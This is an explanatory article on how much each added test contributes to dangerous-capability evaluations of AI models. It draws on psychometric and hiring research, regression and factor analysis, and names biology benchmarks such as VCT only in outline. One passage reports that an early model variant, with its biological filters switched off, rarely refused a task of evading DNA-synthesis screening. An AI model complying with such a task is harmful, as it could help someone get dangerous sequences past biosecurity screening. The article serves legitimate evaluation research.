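# Incremental validity in dangerous-capability evaluation: what each added test contributes

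## What does it mean for an extra test to add information?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as producing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on new models, usually before release. They usually run several to inform one judgement about a model, and the whole set is called a battery. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a new test may mostly repeat what the battery has already shown. Psychologists who tested patients and job applicants had the same problem in the 1950s. They came to use the term "incremental validity" for the improvement in predicting an outcome that comes from adding a test to those already in use.

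Suppose a developer has run five biology tests on a new model. Two are multiple-choice, one on virology and one on laboratory methods. Two others required the model to plan a long piece of laboratory work. In the fifth, a handful of specialists worked with the model and rated how much it helped them. The model scored slightly higher than its predecessor on all five. An outside group now offers a sixth test, also on virology, with new questions and a careful write-up. Whether the developer would learn anything from the model's score on it depends as much on the five existing results as on the sixth test itself.

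### What a battery contains

Question sets that a computer can mark make up a large part of most biology batteries. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight AI laboratories had reported. These question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Those percentages are shares of only ten tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta gave almost no detail of its tests on Llama 4, and Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any.

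The same few question sets appeared repeatedly. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology and 408 in chemistry, many of which Ho and Berg liken to a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to daily laboratory work. It asks a model to interpret figures, manipulate DNA sequences, or find an error planted in a published protocol, though Ho and Berg note that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, often with images, that are meant to be impossible to answer through a web search. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the questions in their own sub-areas. Ho and Berg think VCT is substantially more informative about real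 biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it draws on practical know-how that textbooks leave out.

Other tests give the model a task to complete. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in computer security, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. A cyber range is a larger test that simulates a network of many machines. The model must find a way in and then move from one machine to the next until it reaches a target, so a single failed step can stop the whole attack. The most elaborate tests involve people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they get. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help.

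Developers publish the results in a system card, a public report on the safety testing of a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of these reports and found all of them weaker on examples of test material and on the exact conditions the developer used to draw out the model's abilities.

The cards from autumn 2026 indicate how large a current battery is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists seven chemical and biological tests. Two depend on people: a red-teaming exercise, and a contest in which biologists paired with language-model specialists had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three concern known weapons. These are VCT, a pair of long tasks on acquiring a pathogen end-to-end, and a task of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. The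 other two concern novel weapons, and require the model to design RNA sequences and predict how altered virus shells would function. Anthropic's four cyber tests are a separate battery. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical tests, including one on virus shells that has the same name as one of Anthropic's seven.

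That makes seven or eight tests, compared with the four to ten that Ho and Berg counted in 2025. The counts are too loose to show a trend (Anthropic's table lists expert and non-expert red teaming as one entry), but the tests themselves change quickly. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) identifies several tests in OpenAI's November card that were new to him. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis; the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for solving problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI uses some of its biology tests to assess whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability, two levels in the company's safety policy, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists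 the rest as "additional informational assessments". Such a test has incremental validity if it adds information beyond what the other tests have already established.

### How a valid test can add nothing

The criterion is the real-world outcome that the testers want to predict. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, where 0 means they show no such tendency. A test's validity coefficient is the correlation between its scores and the criterion, and a test with a high coefficient is valid for prediction.

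The following example uses invented figures. The developer has scores for eight models, and someone has also run a proper experiment in which 100 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task with the help of each model. The criterion is the number of novices who succeed with each model. The sixth test can be either the new virology questions or a test of spotting mistakes in photographs of bench work.

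| Model | Average on the five existing tests | Virology test | Photograph test | Novices who succeed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 40 | 35 |
| F | 80 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| G | 80 | 90 | 40 | 35 |
| H | 80 | 90 | 60 | 45 |

The virology test is valid, but it adds no information once the developer knows a model's average on the existing tests. Its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the number of successful novices, which is high for a validity coefficient. Of the four models that average 40 on the existing tests, two scored 30 on the virology test and two scored 50. In each pair, 15 novices succeeded with one model and 25 with the other. The four models with the higher average follow the same pattern. The best forecast is therefore 20 novices for a model in the lower group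 and 40 for one in the upper group, whatever its virology score. The virology test predicts success only because its scores correlate with the average, which has a validity coefficient of 0.89 by itself.

The photograph test has a much lower validity coefficient, 0.45, but it improves the forecast more. Within each group, the models that scored 60 on it helped ten more novices succeed than the models that scored 40, and a developer with both the average and the photograph score could forecast every number in the last column exactly. Anyone who chose the sixth test by its validity coefficient alone would therefore choose the wrong one.

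Real scores are noisier, and the noise can make a redundant test seem to add information. If the five existing tests measure an ability imperfectly, a sixth test of the same ability will improve the forecast a little by averaging out some of the error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how often researchers then wrongly conclude that they have measured something new. The improvement is real, but the developer could have achieved it by lengthening the existing tests.

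A test that once added information can also stop doing so. On VCT, Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, 0.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5, all far above the expert average of 0.221. An older implementation reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scoring them 0.59 and 0.56, and Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. VCT may well separate these models from those of 2023, but so would most other biology tests, and it doesn't usefully rank the models that a developer has to decide about now.

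### What Sechrest asked of a new test

Hunsley and Meyer (2003) recount in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* that by the late 1950s, some testing specialists had begun to argue that a new test for choosing staff should improve on the best method already available. Lee Sechrest named the idea in 1963, in "Incremental validity: A recommendation". Sechrest accepted the usual evidence, that a test agrees with other measures of the same trait and differs from measures of other traits, but thought it insufficient for a test meant for practical use. Such a test also had to improve prediction over what the psychologist would have known anyway, which included at least a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Sechrest would have liked it to add something beyond simpler and cheaper tests too.

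For an AI model, the equivalent of the case history is its record on general benchmarks and the results of its predecessors, which can be extensive. METR, an organisation that assesses what AI models can do autonomously, studied the ability of Mythos 5.1 to carry out AI research. Its main evidence was the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, all provided by Anthropic, together with background on earlier models (METR, 2026). METR also ran a small number of its own tests to complement this evidence. By Sechrest's rule, each of those tests would have to add information beyond the 212 scores and the interview. This standard is strict but fair, because METR already had the scores.

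Not all tests of people have added information. Hunsley and Meyer describe a 1984 review by Howard Garb, who found only 32 usable studies. Biographical data and some personality and neuropsychological tests improved on other information, but videotapes of interviews added nothing to the transcripts. Parts of a single test result can also differ in whether they add information. In a study of schoolchildren by Watkins and Glutting, a child's average score across the parts of an intelligence test predicted achievement in reading and mathematics. The pattern of high and low scores added significantly to that prediction, but how widely the scores spread around the average did not.

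Those studies put test scores into an equation. Another design in Hunsley and Meyer's survey looks at the people who use the scores. Schwartz and Wiedel gave six junior doctors the records of thirteen neurological patients and, in half the cases, a personality-test profile as well. The diagnoses were more accurate with the profile. This design suits AI safety testing fairly well, because the verdict in a system card comes from people who weigh the results. A developer could withhold the sixth test's result from half of its assessors and at least find out whether it changed anyone's judgment. Outsiders currently have no basis for even guessing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that the new model falls short of the next biological threshold, but complains that readers do not know what kind of higher number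 would have crossed it.

### Measuring, predicting and adding

People who dispute whether a test is good may be asking whether it measures what its makers claim, whether it predicts harm, or whether it predicts harm better than what is already known. The answers to these questions differ in practice, and people often mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

Measurement in the field is generally poor. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, most of them unrelated to weapons. Only about half came with a justification that they measure what they should. About half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear and uncontested definition of it, and just 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. The DNA-screening task in Anthropic's battery has a similar problem. Anthropic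 intends to drop it from future cards because a good score may not mean that the DNA would work in a living cell. The automatic marking can reject an approach that might succeed and pass one that would yield no functioning virus.

VCT does better here because it plausibly measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, but that doesn't show that it predicts harm. Ho and Berg point out that a poor result on a biology question set is good evidence that a model adds little risk, whereas a strong result is highly ambiguous, because the questions leave out manual skill and access to a laboratory. If the model has already done well on two question sets and the sixth test is another, a good score still leaves those things unmeasured. Actual attacks are far too rare to correlate with scores, so researchers need a stand-in such as an uplift trial. Hunsley and Meyer cite a warning in Anne Anastasi's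 textbook on psychological testing that even a sound test is likely to improve prediction of very rare events by only a tiny amount.

Developers make rough judgements of incremental validity, without using the term. Anthropic says that it may skip uplift trials and other laborious work for models that do not push the frontier, since these are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". The results of some of its repeated testing look predictable in hindsight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reports that the two models differed only modestly across the chemical and biological evaluations. Someone who knew that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many general evaluations could have guessed this, although a test result is a better basis for releasing a model than a guess.

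What a test adds also depends on the judgement it informs, so a measure can be useful for one purpose and redundant for another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, reports mixed changes in biological capability from earlier models and no distinct step up, so OpenAI learned little there that it could not have expected. The surprising result was on SecureBio's benchmark for evading DNA screening, a task much like those Anthropic is retiring as a measure of capability. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused the task, whereas earlier models had refused it under the same condition. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

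## How is the contribution of an extra test calculated?

Psychologists usually work out what an extra test contributes by predicting the criterion with and without it. They make these predictions by regression, which finds the weights that turn a set of test scores into the closest prediction of an outcome. They measure accuracy as R-squared, the share of the variance in the criterion that the predictions explain. An R-squared of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means they are all exactly right.

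The standard procedure is hierarchical regression. The analyst predicts the criterion from the old tests and records the R-squared, then adds the new test, recalculates all the weights and subtracts the first R-squared from the second to get the gain. Because the old tests are entered first, anything that the old and new tests could both have predicted counts toward the old tests. The calculation applies Sechrest's requirement that a new test improve on what the psychologist already knows.

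### One old test and one new one

With a single old test, three correlations are enough to calculate the gain. Let r₁ be the validity coefficient of the old test, r₂ that of the new test, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two tests. Then:

gain in R-squared = (r₂ − r₁·r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁·r₁₂ is the validity coefficient the new test would have if it predicted the criterion only through what it shares with the old test. Subtracting this product from the new test's actual validity coefficient leaves the part that the old test doesn't account for. The denominator is the share of the new test's variance that the old test cannot predict.

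The formula shows why the virology test in the invented example of eight models was valid but added nothing. The average on the five existing tests had a validity coefficient of 0.894 and a correlation of 0.894 with the virology test. The product is 0.80, which equals the virology test's own validity coefficient, so the gain is zero. The photograph test had a validity coefficient of only 0.447, but it was uncorrelated with the average, so its gain was 0.447 squared, or 0.20, which was all the variance the average had left unexplained.

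Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. Suppose an old test has a validity coefficient of 0.60, and so explains 0.36 of the variance by itself, and a new test has a coefficient of 0.55. With both coefficients held fixed, the new test adds 0.083 to the explained variance if the tests correlate at 0.50, 0.015 if they correlate at 0.79, and 0.0005 if they correlate at 0.90. AI benchmarks on related subjects often correlate at about 0.79.

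These gains are easier to judge as reductions in forecast error. Suppose that the number of novices who succeed, out of 100, has a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 10 across models. A forecast from the old test alone is typically off by 8.0 novices. Adding the new test reduces this error to 7.5 if the tests correlate at 0.50, but only to 7.9 if they correlate at 0.79.

The same reasoning works for a whole battery. The analyst predicts the new test's scores from all the old tests, then correlates the part of each score that the prediction misses with the criterion. The gain is the square of this correlation. A developer can compute the remainder, the part the prediction misses, without any data on the criterion. If the old tests predict the new scores almost perfectly, the remainder is probably mostly measurement error, which can't predict anything.

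### Why similar tests reach a ceiling

A second formula covers a battery of k tests that all have the same validity coefficient, r, and all correlate with one another at the same level, ρ. Since nothing distinguishes the tests, the best forecast weights them equally. Its correlation with the criterion is:

R = r·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Suppose that k tests each have a correlation of r with the criterion and ρ with one another, and that the tests and the criterion are all scaled to a variance of 1. The covariance of the total score with the criterion is kr, so each new test increases it by r. The variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)ρ, where the second term comes from the overlap between pairs of tests and eventually outgrows the first. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the total and the criterion, R = kr/√(k + k(k − 1)ρ). As k increases,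 R approaches a ceiling of r/√ρ.

The table shows R for tests with a validity coefficient of 0.50.

| Number of tests | R if the tests correlate at 0.79 | R if the tests correlate at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.548 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.822 |
| No limit | 0.563 | 0.913 |

Ten tests that correlate with each other at 0.79 predict less well than two that correlate at 0.30. When the correlation is 0.79, adding a second test gives nearly half of the improvement that adding any number of tests could give.

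The ceiling exists because averaging many similar tests cancels out what is specific to each and leaves what they have in common. In this simplified battery, r/√ρ is the validity coefficient that the common part would have if the developer could measure it without error. If novices' success also depends on something that none of the tests measure, such as manual skill, adding a test of that skill might raise the ceiling, but adding more tests of the same kind will not.

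Real test batteries are less uniform than the formula assumes, so it is only a guide. Five uncorrelated tests, each with a validity coefficient of 0.50, would together explain 125% of the variance, which is impossible, so there can be at most four such tests. A developer should therefore not expect to find many tests that are all strongly valid and independent.

### Weak and irrelevant tests that help

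The photograph test was weakly valid but contributed more than the virology test, and the same can happen in less extreme cases. In the worked example, the new test had a validity coefficient of 0.55 but added only 0.015 because it correlated at 0.79 with the old one. A test with a coefficient of only 0.20 would add 0.04 if it did not correlate with the old test at all, and any uncorrelated test with a coefficient above about 0.12 would add more than the near-duplicate. But low overlap alone does not make a test worth adding, because a test whose scores are mostly noise has a low correlation with everything, including the criterion.

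Even a test with no validity can improve a forecast. Suppose that the questions of a virology test have leaked into the training data of some models. Those models score higher because they have memorised answers, which makes them no more useful to a novice in a laboratory. A separate measure of memorisation might not correlate with novices' success, but it would still help because the analyst could use it to correct the inflated virology scores.

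*Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) gives the classical definition of suppression, in which a variable that has no correlation with the outcome raises R-squared when it is added to the regression. In the two-test formula, if r₁ is 0.60, r₂ is 0 and the tests correlate at 0.50, the second test adds 0.12 to R-squared, more than the 0.083 added by the valid test with the same overlap.

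A valid test can also have a negative weight. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, show that when two tests both have positive validity coefficients, the weaker test's weight turns negative if the correlation between the tests exceeds the smaller coefficient divided by the larger. In their example, the coefficients are 0.44 and 0.10, which gives a ratio of 0.23. The tests correlate at 0.60, well above that ratio, so the weights are 0.59 and −0.26. For the pair with coefficients of 0.60 and 0.55, the ratio is 0.92. The gain would be slightly larger at a correlation of 0.95 than at 0.90, but only because a higher score on the new test would lower the forecast.

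Few regulators would accept a rule under which a better score on a pathogen test lowered the estimated risk. It is also unclear how often such suppression effects are real. *What makes domain knowledge difficult*, a study of why some knowledge questions are harder than others, describes a disagreement among statisticians about whether suppression sometimes just reflects an unstable regression. The suppression effect it found held up under several other methods, including tests on data not used in the fitting. A negative weight in a safety battery should pass at least the same checks, and there should be an explanation for it, such as memorisation.

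### Few models and many tests

A regression fits chance variation in the data as well as real patterns, so R-squared never falls when an analyst adds a test, even if the new scores are random numbers. With eight models and five tests, adding a column of random numbers will on average explain half of the variance the five tests left unexplained. Seven random columns alone would fit any eight results exactly. With 100 models and five tests, an added random column would on average explain only about 1% of the remaining variance.

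Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, recount that for decades, studies of the same hiring test for the same job produced different validity coefficients. Researchers concluded that the jobs differed in subtle ways that nobody could detect. In the late 1970s they discovered that most of the differences were statistical artefacts, the largest of which came from studying only 40 to 70 employees at a time. With 50 employees and a true coefficient of 0.50, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11, so coefficients of 0.40 and 0.60 would both be unsurprising. A study that compares AI models may well have fewer than 50 cases.

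The usual remedy is to judge the forecast on models that were not used to fit the weights. The analyst leaves out one model, fits both regressions to the rest, and predicts the omitted model's result with and without the new test. After repeating this for every model, the analyst compares the two sets of errors. A useless test tends to make these forecasts worse, so an improvement is stronger evidence that the test adds information. If the analyst picked the new test as the best of twenty candidates, the analyst has to repeat that selection in every round, without the omitted model. Otherwise, the estimated gain will partly reflect luck in the selection.

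Leaving out one model at a time is a lenient way to check the forecasts, because models from the same developer are often similar. For example, Claude Opus 5 is easier to predict if Claude Mythos 5 is still in the data. Leaving out all of a developer's models together would be stricter. Fitting the weights to older models and predicting newer ones would come closest to the developer's real task, which is to judge a model that did not exist when the tests were chosen.

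### When a duplicate looks like a discovery

A second test that measures the same ability as the first can still improve out-of-sample prediction, because combining the two scores averages out some of the measurement error. Out-of-sample prediction therefore does not reveal that the second test is a duplicate. Suppose that an ability correlates at 0.50 with the criterion and that two tests each measure it with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance in their scores is not measurement error. Each test then correlates at 0.447 with the criterion and at 0.80 with the other test. Adding the second test raises R-squared from 0.200 to 0.222. Further duplicates could not raise it above 0.25, the share of the criterion's variance that the ability itself explains.

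Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this situation would mislead researchers, who often take a statistically significant contribution from each test as evidence of two different abilities. With 300 cases, both tests would make a significant contribution more than 65% of the time.

Their illustration uses ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions with the same settings, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths over and above heat 92% of the time. Similarly, if a general index measures a model's ability imperfectly, a biology test could appear to add predictive information even when it only measures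 that same general ability.

The table gives Westfall and Yarkoni's error rates for several kinds of study. In each, the old measure captures an ability imperfectly and the new measure adds nothing beyond that ability, so a sound method would report a contribution in 5% of studies. The second column gives the ability's correlation with the new measure, which is the same as its correlation with the outcome.

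| Cases | Correlation | False findings at reliability 0.40 | False findings at reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

An extra test can seem to add new information when it only helps average out measurement error. Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely, because a large study can detect even the small gain that averaging produces. The risk is usually highest when the scores have moderate reliability, between about 0.3 and 0.7. If the scores are mostly noise, the study detects nothing, and if they are nearly perfect, there is almost no error left to average out. In a study of 30 AI models, overfitting would probably be a more serious problem, but a reliable baseline would still matter.

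Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which treats each score as an imperfect measure of an underlying ability and estimates the measurement error. They tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, were supposed to be the same in both. In ordinary regressions, the two scores for each trait appeared to contribute separately to predicting many of 60 kinds of behaviour. There were almost no such cases when they used structural equation models.

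This method requires a lot of data, especially when the old measure is unreliable. Detecting a moderate independent contribution (a correlation of 0.3 after the adjustment) is harder when the old and new measures overlap heavily. In that case, for an 80% chance of detection, a study needs about 80 cases if the old measure is perfectly reliable, about 180 if its reliability is 0.80, and about 1,200 if it is 0.40. Analysts with less data can still check whether their conclusion holds across a range of assumed reliabilities. This check would be a reasonable minimum for anyone who says that a new biology test measures something the general benchmarks miss.

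The right way to show that a new test is better than an old one is to test the difference between their contributions directly. Showing that only the new test is significant when both are in the regression is not enough, since one test may fall just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. Westfall and Yarkoni found that relying on this comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion more than half the time.

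### Dividing the credit among overlapping tests

When tests overlap in what they predict, hierarchical regression attributes all of the overlap to whichever tests are entered first. This is appropriate for a developer deciding whether to buy a sixth test, because they have already paid for the first five. It is less helpful to someone designing a battery from scratch, who has no existing tests to enter first.

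Dominance analysis measures each test's contribution in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which tests are added. The analyst calculates the gain in R-squared from adding the test to each combination of the other tests, including none at all. The analyst then averages the gains within each size of combination, and averages those averages. For seven tests, this takes 127 regressions. The resulting shares add up to the R-squared of the full battery.

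The two tests in the earlier example have validity coefficients of 0.60 and 0.55 and correlate at 0.79. Alone, the first explains 0.360 of the variance and the second 0.303. Added to the other, the first contributes 0.073 and the second 0.015. Each test's dominance share is the average of its two figures, which gives 0.216 and 0.159. The second test is therefore credited with 42% of the explained variance, even though the forecast would be almost as good without it. Dominance analysis is a fair way to describe how useful each test is across many possible batteries, but a large share is not a reason to add a test to a particular battery.

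The intermediate steps can be more informative than the final shares. A test's average gain normally shrinks as more tests are added to the regression, and a gain that grows is a sign of suppression. *The relative importance of affect variability and mean levels of affect*, a study of people learning a complex task, reports such a case. Fluctuation in positive mood had almost no correlation with inattention, but it explained 0.011 of the variance alongside one other predictor and 0.022 alongside all of them.

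How to divide the credit between tests depends partly on theory. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, combined many studies to measure what narrow mental abilities, such as processing speed, add to a measure of general ability. General ability alone explained 12% of the variance in job-training performance, and six narrow abilities explained another 33%. Nye and colleagues also used relative weights analysis, which divides credit in a similar way to dominance analysis, and it assigned only 9% of the explained variance to general ability. But they point out that this conflicts with the leading theory of intelligence, in which everything the narrow abilities share belongs to the general factor. The same objection would apply to AI benchmarks if one general ability causes most of their overlap.

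Nye and colleagues' results also show how unstable individual weights can be. In the regression for job training, general ability had a weight of −1.08, which taken at face value would mean that recruits with higher general ability learned less. Ridge regression, which shrinks the extreme weights that overlapping tests produce, changed this to 0.01. The ordinary regression also gave its largest positive weights to quantitative knowledge and to reading and writing, which correlate highly with general ability. Ridge regression and relative weights analysis ranked general knowledge and processing speed highest, which correlate with it only moderately. Earlier researchers had concluded that narrow abilities add almost nothing, but according to Nye and colleagues they had mostly studied abilities that correlate very highly with general ability. Similarly, even if the biology tests in a battery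 add nothing to a general index, a biology test that correlates less with the index might add something.

### What extra tests add in hiring

The best-known figures on incremental validity come from research on hiring. Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of this research, and their criterion was job performance, usually rated by a supervisor. They started from a test of general mental ability, which had a validity coefficient of 0.51 in data on more than 32,000 employees, and calculated how much validity each of 18 other methods would add.

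Work samples were the most valid method, but integrity tests added more. Work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, had a coefficient of 0.54 and raised the correlation between forecast and performance from 0.51 to 0.63. Integrity tests had a coefficient of only 0.41 but raised the correlation to 0.65, because their scores do not correlate with mental ability. Biographical questionnaires had a coefficient of 0.35 and raised the correlation only to 0.52. Schmidt and Hunter explain that these questionnaires partly measure mental ability indirectly.

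Much of this evidence depended on a correction for restricted range. An employer can measure job performance only for the people it hired, and their test scores vary less than those of all applicants. This narrower spread lowers the correlation between scores and performance. For example, a validity coefficient of 0.70 among all applicants would fall to about 0.51 if the employer hired the top-scoring half. Researchers therefore adjust the coefficients upwards to estimate what they would be for all applicants.

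In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that these adjustments had often been far too large. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of that among all applicants. The correction factor is then 1.67, which raises a small coefficient by about two-thirds. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had given the test to existing employees, whom the employer had hired by some other method. Unless that method correlated very strongly with the test, the spread of scores would hardly have narrowed, and the appropriate correction was usually below 10%. Earlier analysts had applied the large correction to these studies too.

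Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list the old and new estimates side by side. The coefficient for mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Some of the changes for other methods reflect newer data as well as smaller corrections. The gains in the table below come from applying the two-test formula to both sets of figures. The last column is approximate because it keeps Schmidt and Hunter's correlations between the tests.

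| Test added to mental ability | Correlation with mental ability | Validity coefficient, 1998 | Gain in R-squared, 1998 | Validity coefficient, revised | Gain in R-squared, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | 0 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Work sample | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Structured interview | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
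| Biographical questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The biographical questionnaire went from adding almost nothing to adding more than a work sample, although its own validity coefficient barely changed. Most of what it now adds comes from the drop in the coefficient for mental ability. An error in the validity of the first test therefore changes the apparent contribution of every test added after it.

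Mental ability also lost much of its incremental validity. Sackett and colleagues calculated the effect of removing it from a battery of six hiring methods. On the old estimates, the correlation between predicted and actual performance fell from 0.66 to 0.46. On the new ones, it fell from 0.61 to 0.56, so the gain in R-squared from including mental ability shrank from 0.22 to 0.06. Berry, Lievens and colleagues likewise concluded in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (2024) that leaving out mental ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity. One of the six methods, a test of judgement in workplace situations, received a weight of −0.13 despite a validity coefficient of 0.26, so negative weights do occur in practice.

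Critics of the revision include Oh, Le and Roth, who identified conditions in which restricted range does matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist but consider them rare, because the test must correlate above 0.70 with the original hiring method and the employer must have hired no more than a tenth of applicants. Even an agreed average would not reliably predict validity in any one workplace. For structured interviews, the average coefficient is 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66.

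AI developers face restricted range too, since they reserve their most laborious tests for models that already lead on general benchmarks. Suppose a general index and a biology test have validity coefficients of 0.60 and 0.55 across all models and correlate at 0.79. If a study includes only the top half of models on the index, the index's R-squared falls from 0.36 to about 0.17, while the gain from the biology test rises from 0.015 to about 0.020. The biology test would look more valuable relative to the index, even though neither had changed. An employer can correct for this because it wants to know about all applicants. A developer is usually deciding about a model near the top of the range or beyond it, so a coefficient corrected to cover every model since 2023 would describe the wrong group of models.

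## How much do AI benchmarks overlap?

AI benchmarks overlap heavily, even when they cover different subjects. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation compares how two tests order the models and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks on different subjects. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI publishes a general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks. That figure is partly circular because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

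A battery of seven tests has 21 pairwise correlations, but these do not show how many separate abilities lie behind the scores. A new test might correlate only weakly with each old test yet be almost entirely predictable from all of them together. Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, also works when the test-takers are AI models and the tests are benchmarks.

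### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each column is rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with different scoring systems count equally. The analyst then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns and assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a part peculiar to that benchmark:

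score on benchmark j = λⱼ₁·f₁ + λⱼ₂·f₂ + … + eⱼ

Here f₁ and f₂ are a model's levels on the factors. The weights λ, called loadings, measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The software searches for the loadings that most closely reproduce all the observed correlations at once. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so with a single factor and a loading of 0.9, eⱼ accounts for the remaining 19%.

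A new benchmark can improve a forecast by making the estimates of the factors more precise, which a duplicate test would also do. Any other improvement has to come from eⱼ, the part of the benchmark's score that the factors don't explain. eⱼ combines measurement error with any skill that no other benchmark in the set requires, and factor analysis cannot separate the two.

With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually "rotate" the solution until each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name. The names are only interpretations of the benchmarks with the highest loadings. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had language models propose the names.

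The hardest decision is how many factors to keep, and the usual rules rely on eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue of a correlation table is the variance of its first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. Each later eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The eigenvalues of twelve benchmarks add up to 12, so an eigenvalue of 1 equals the variance of one benchmark. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, or 81% of the total, and the other eleven would each be 0.21.

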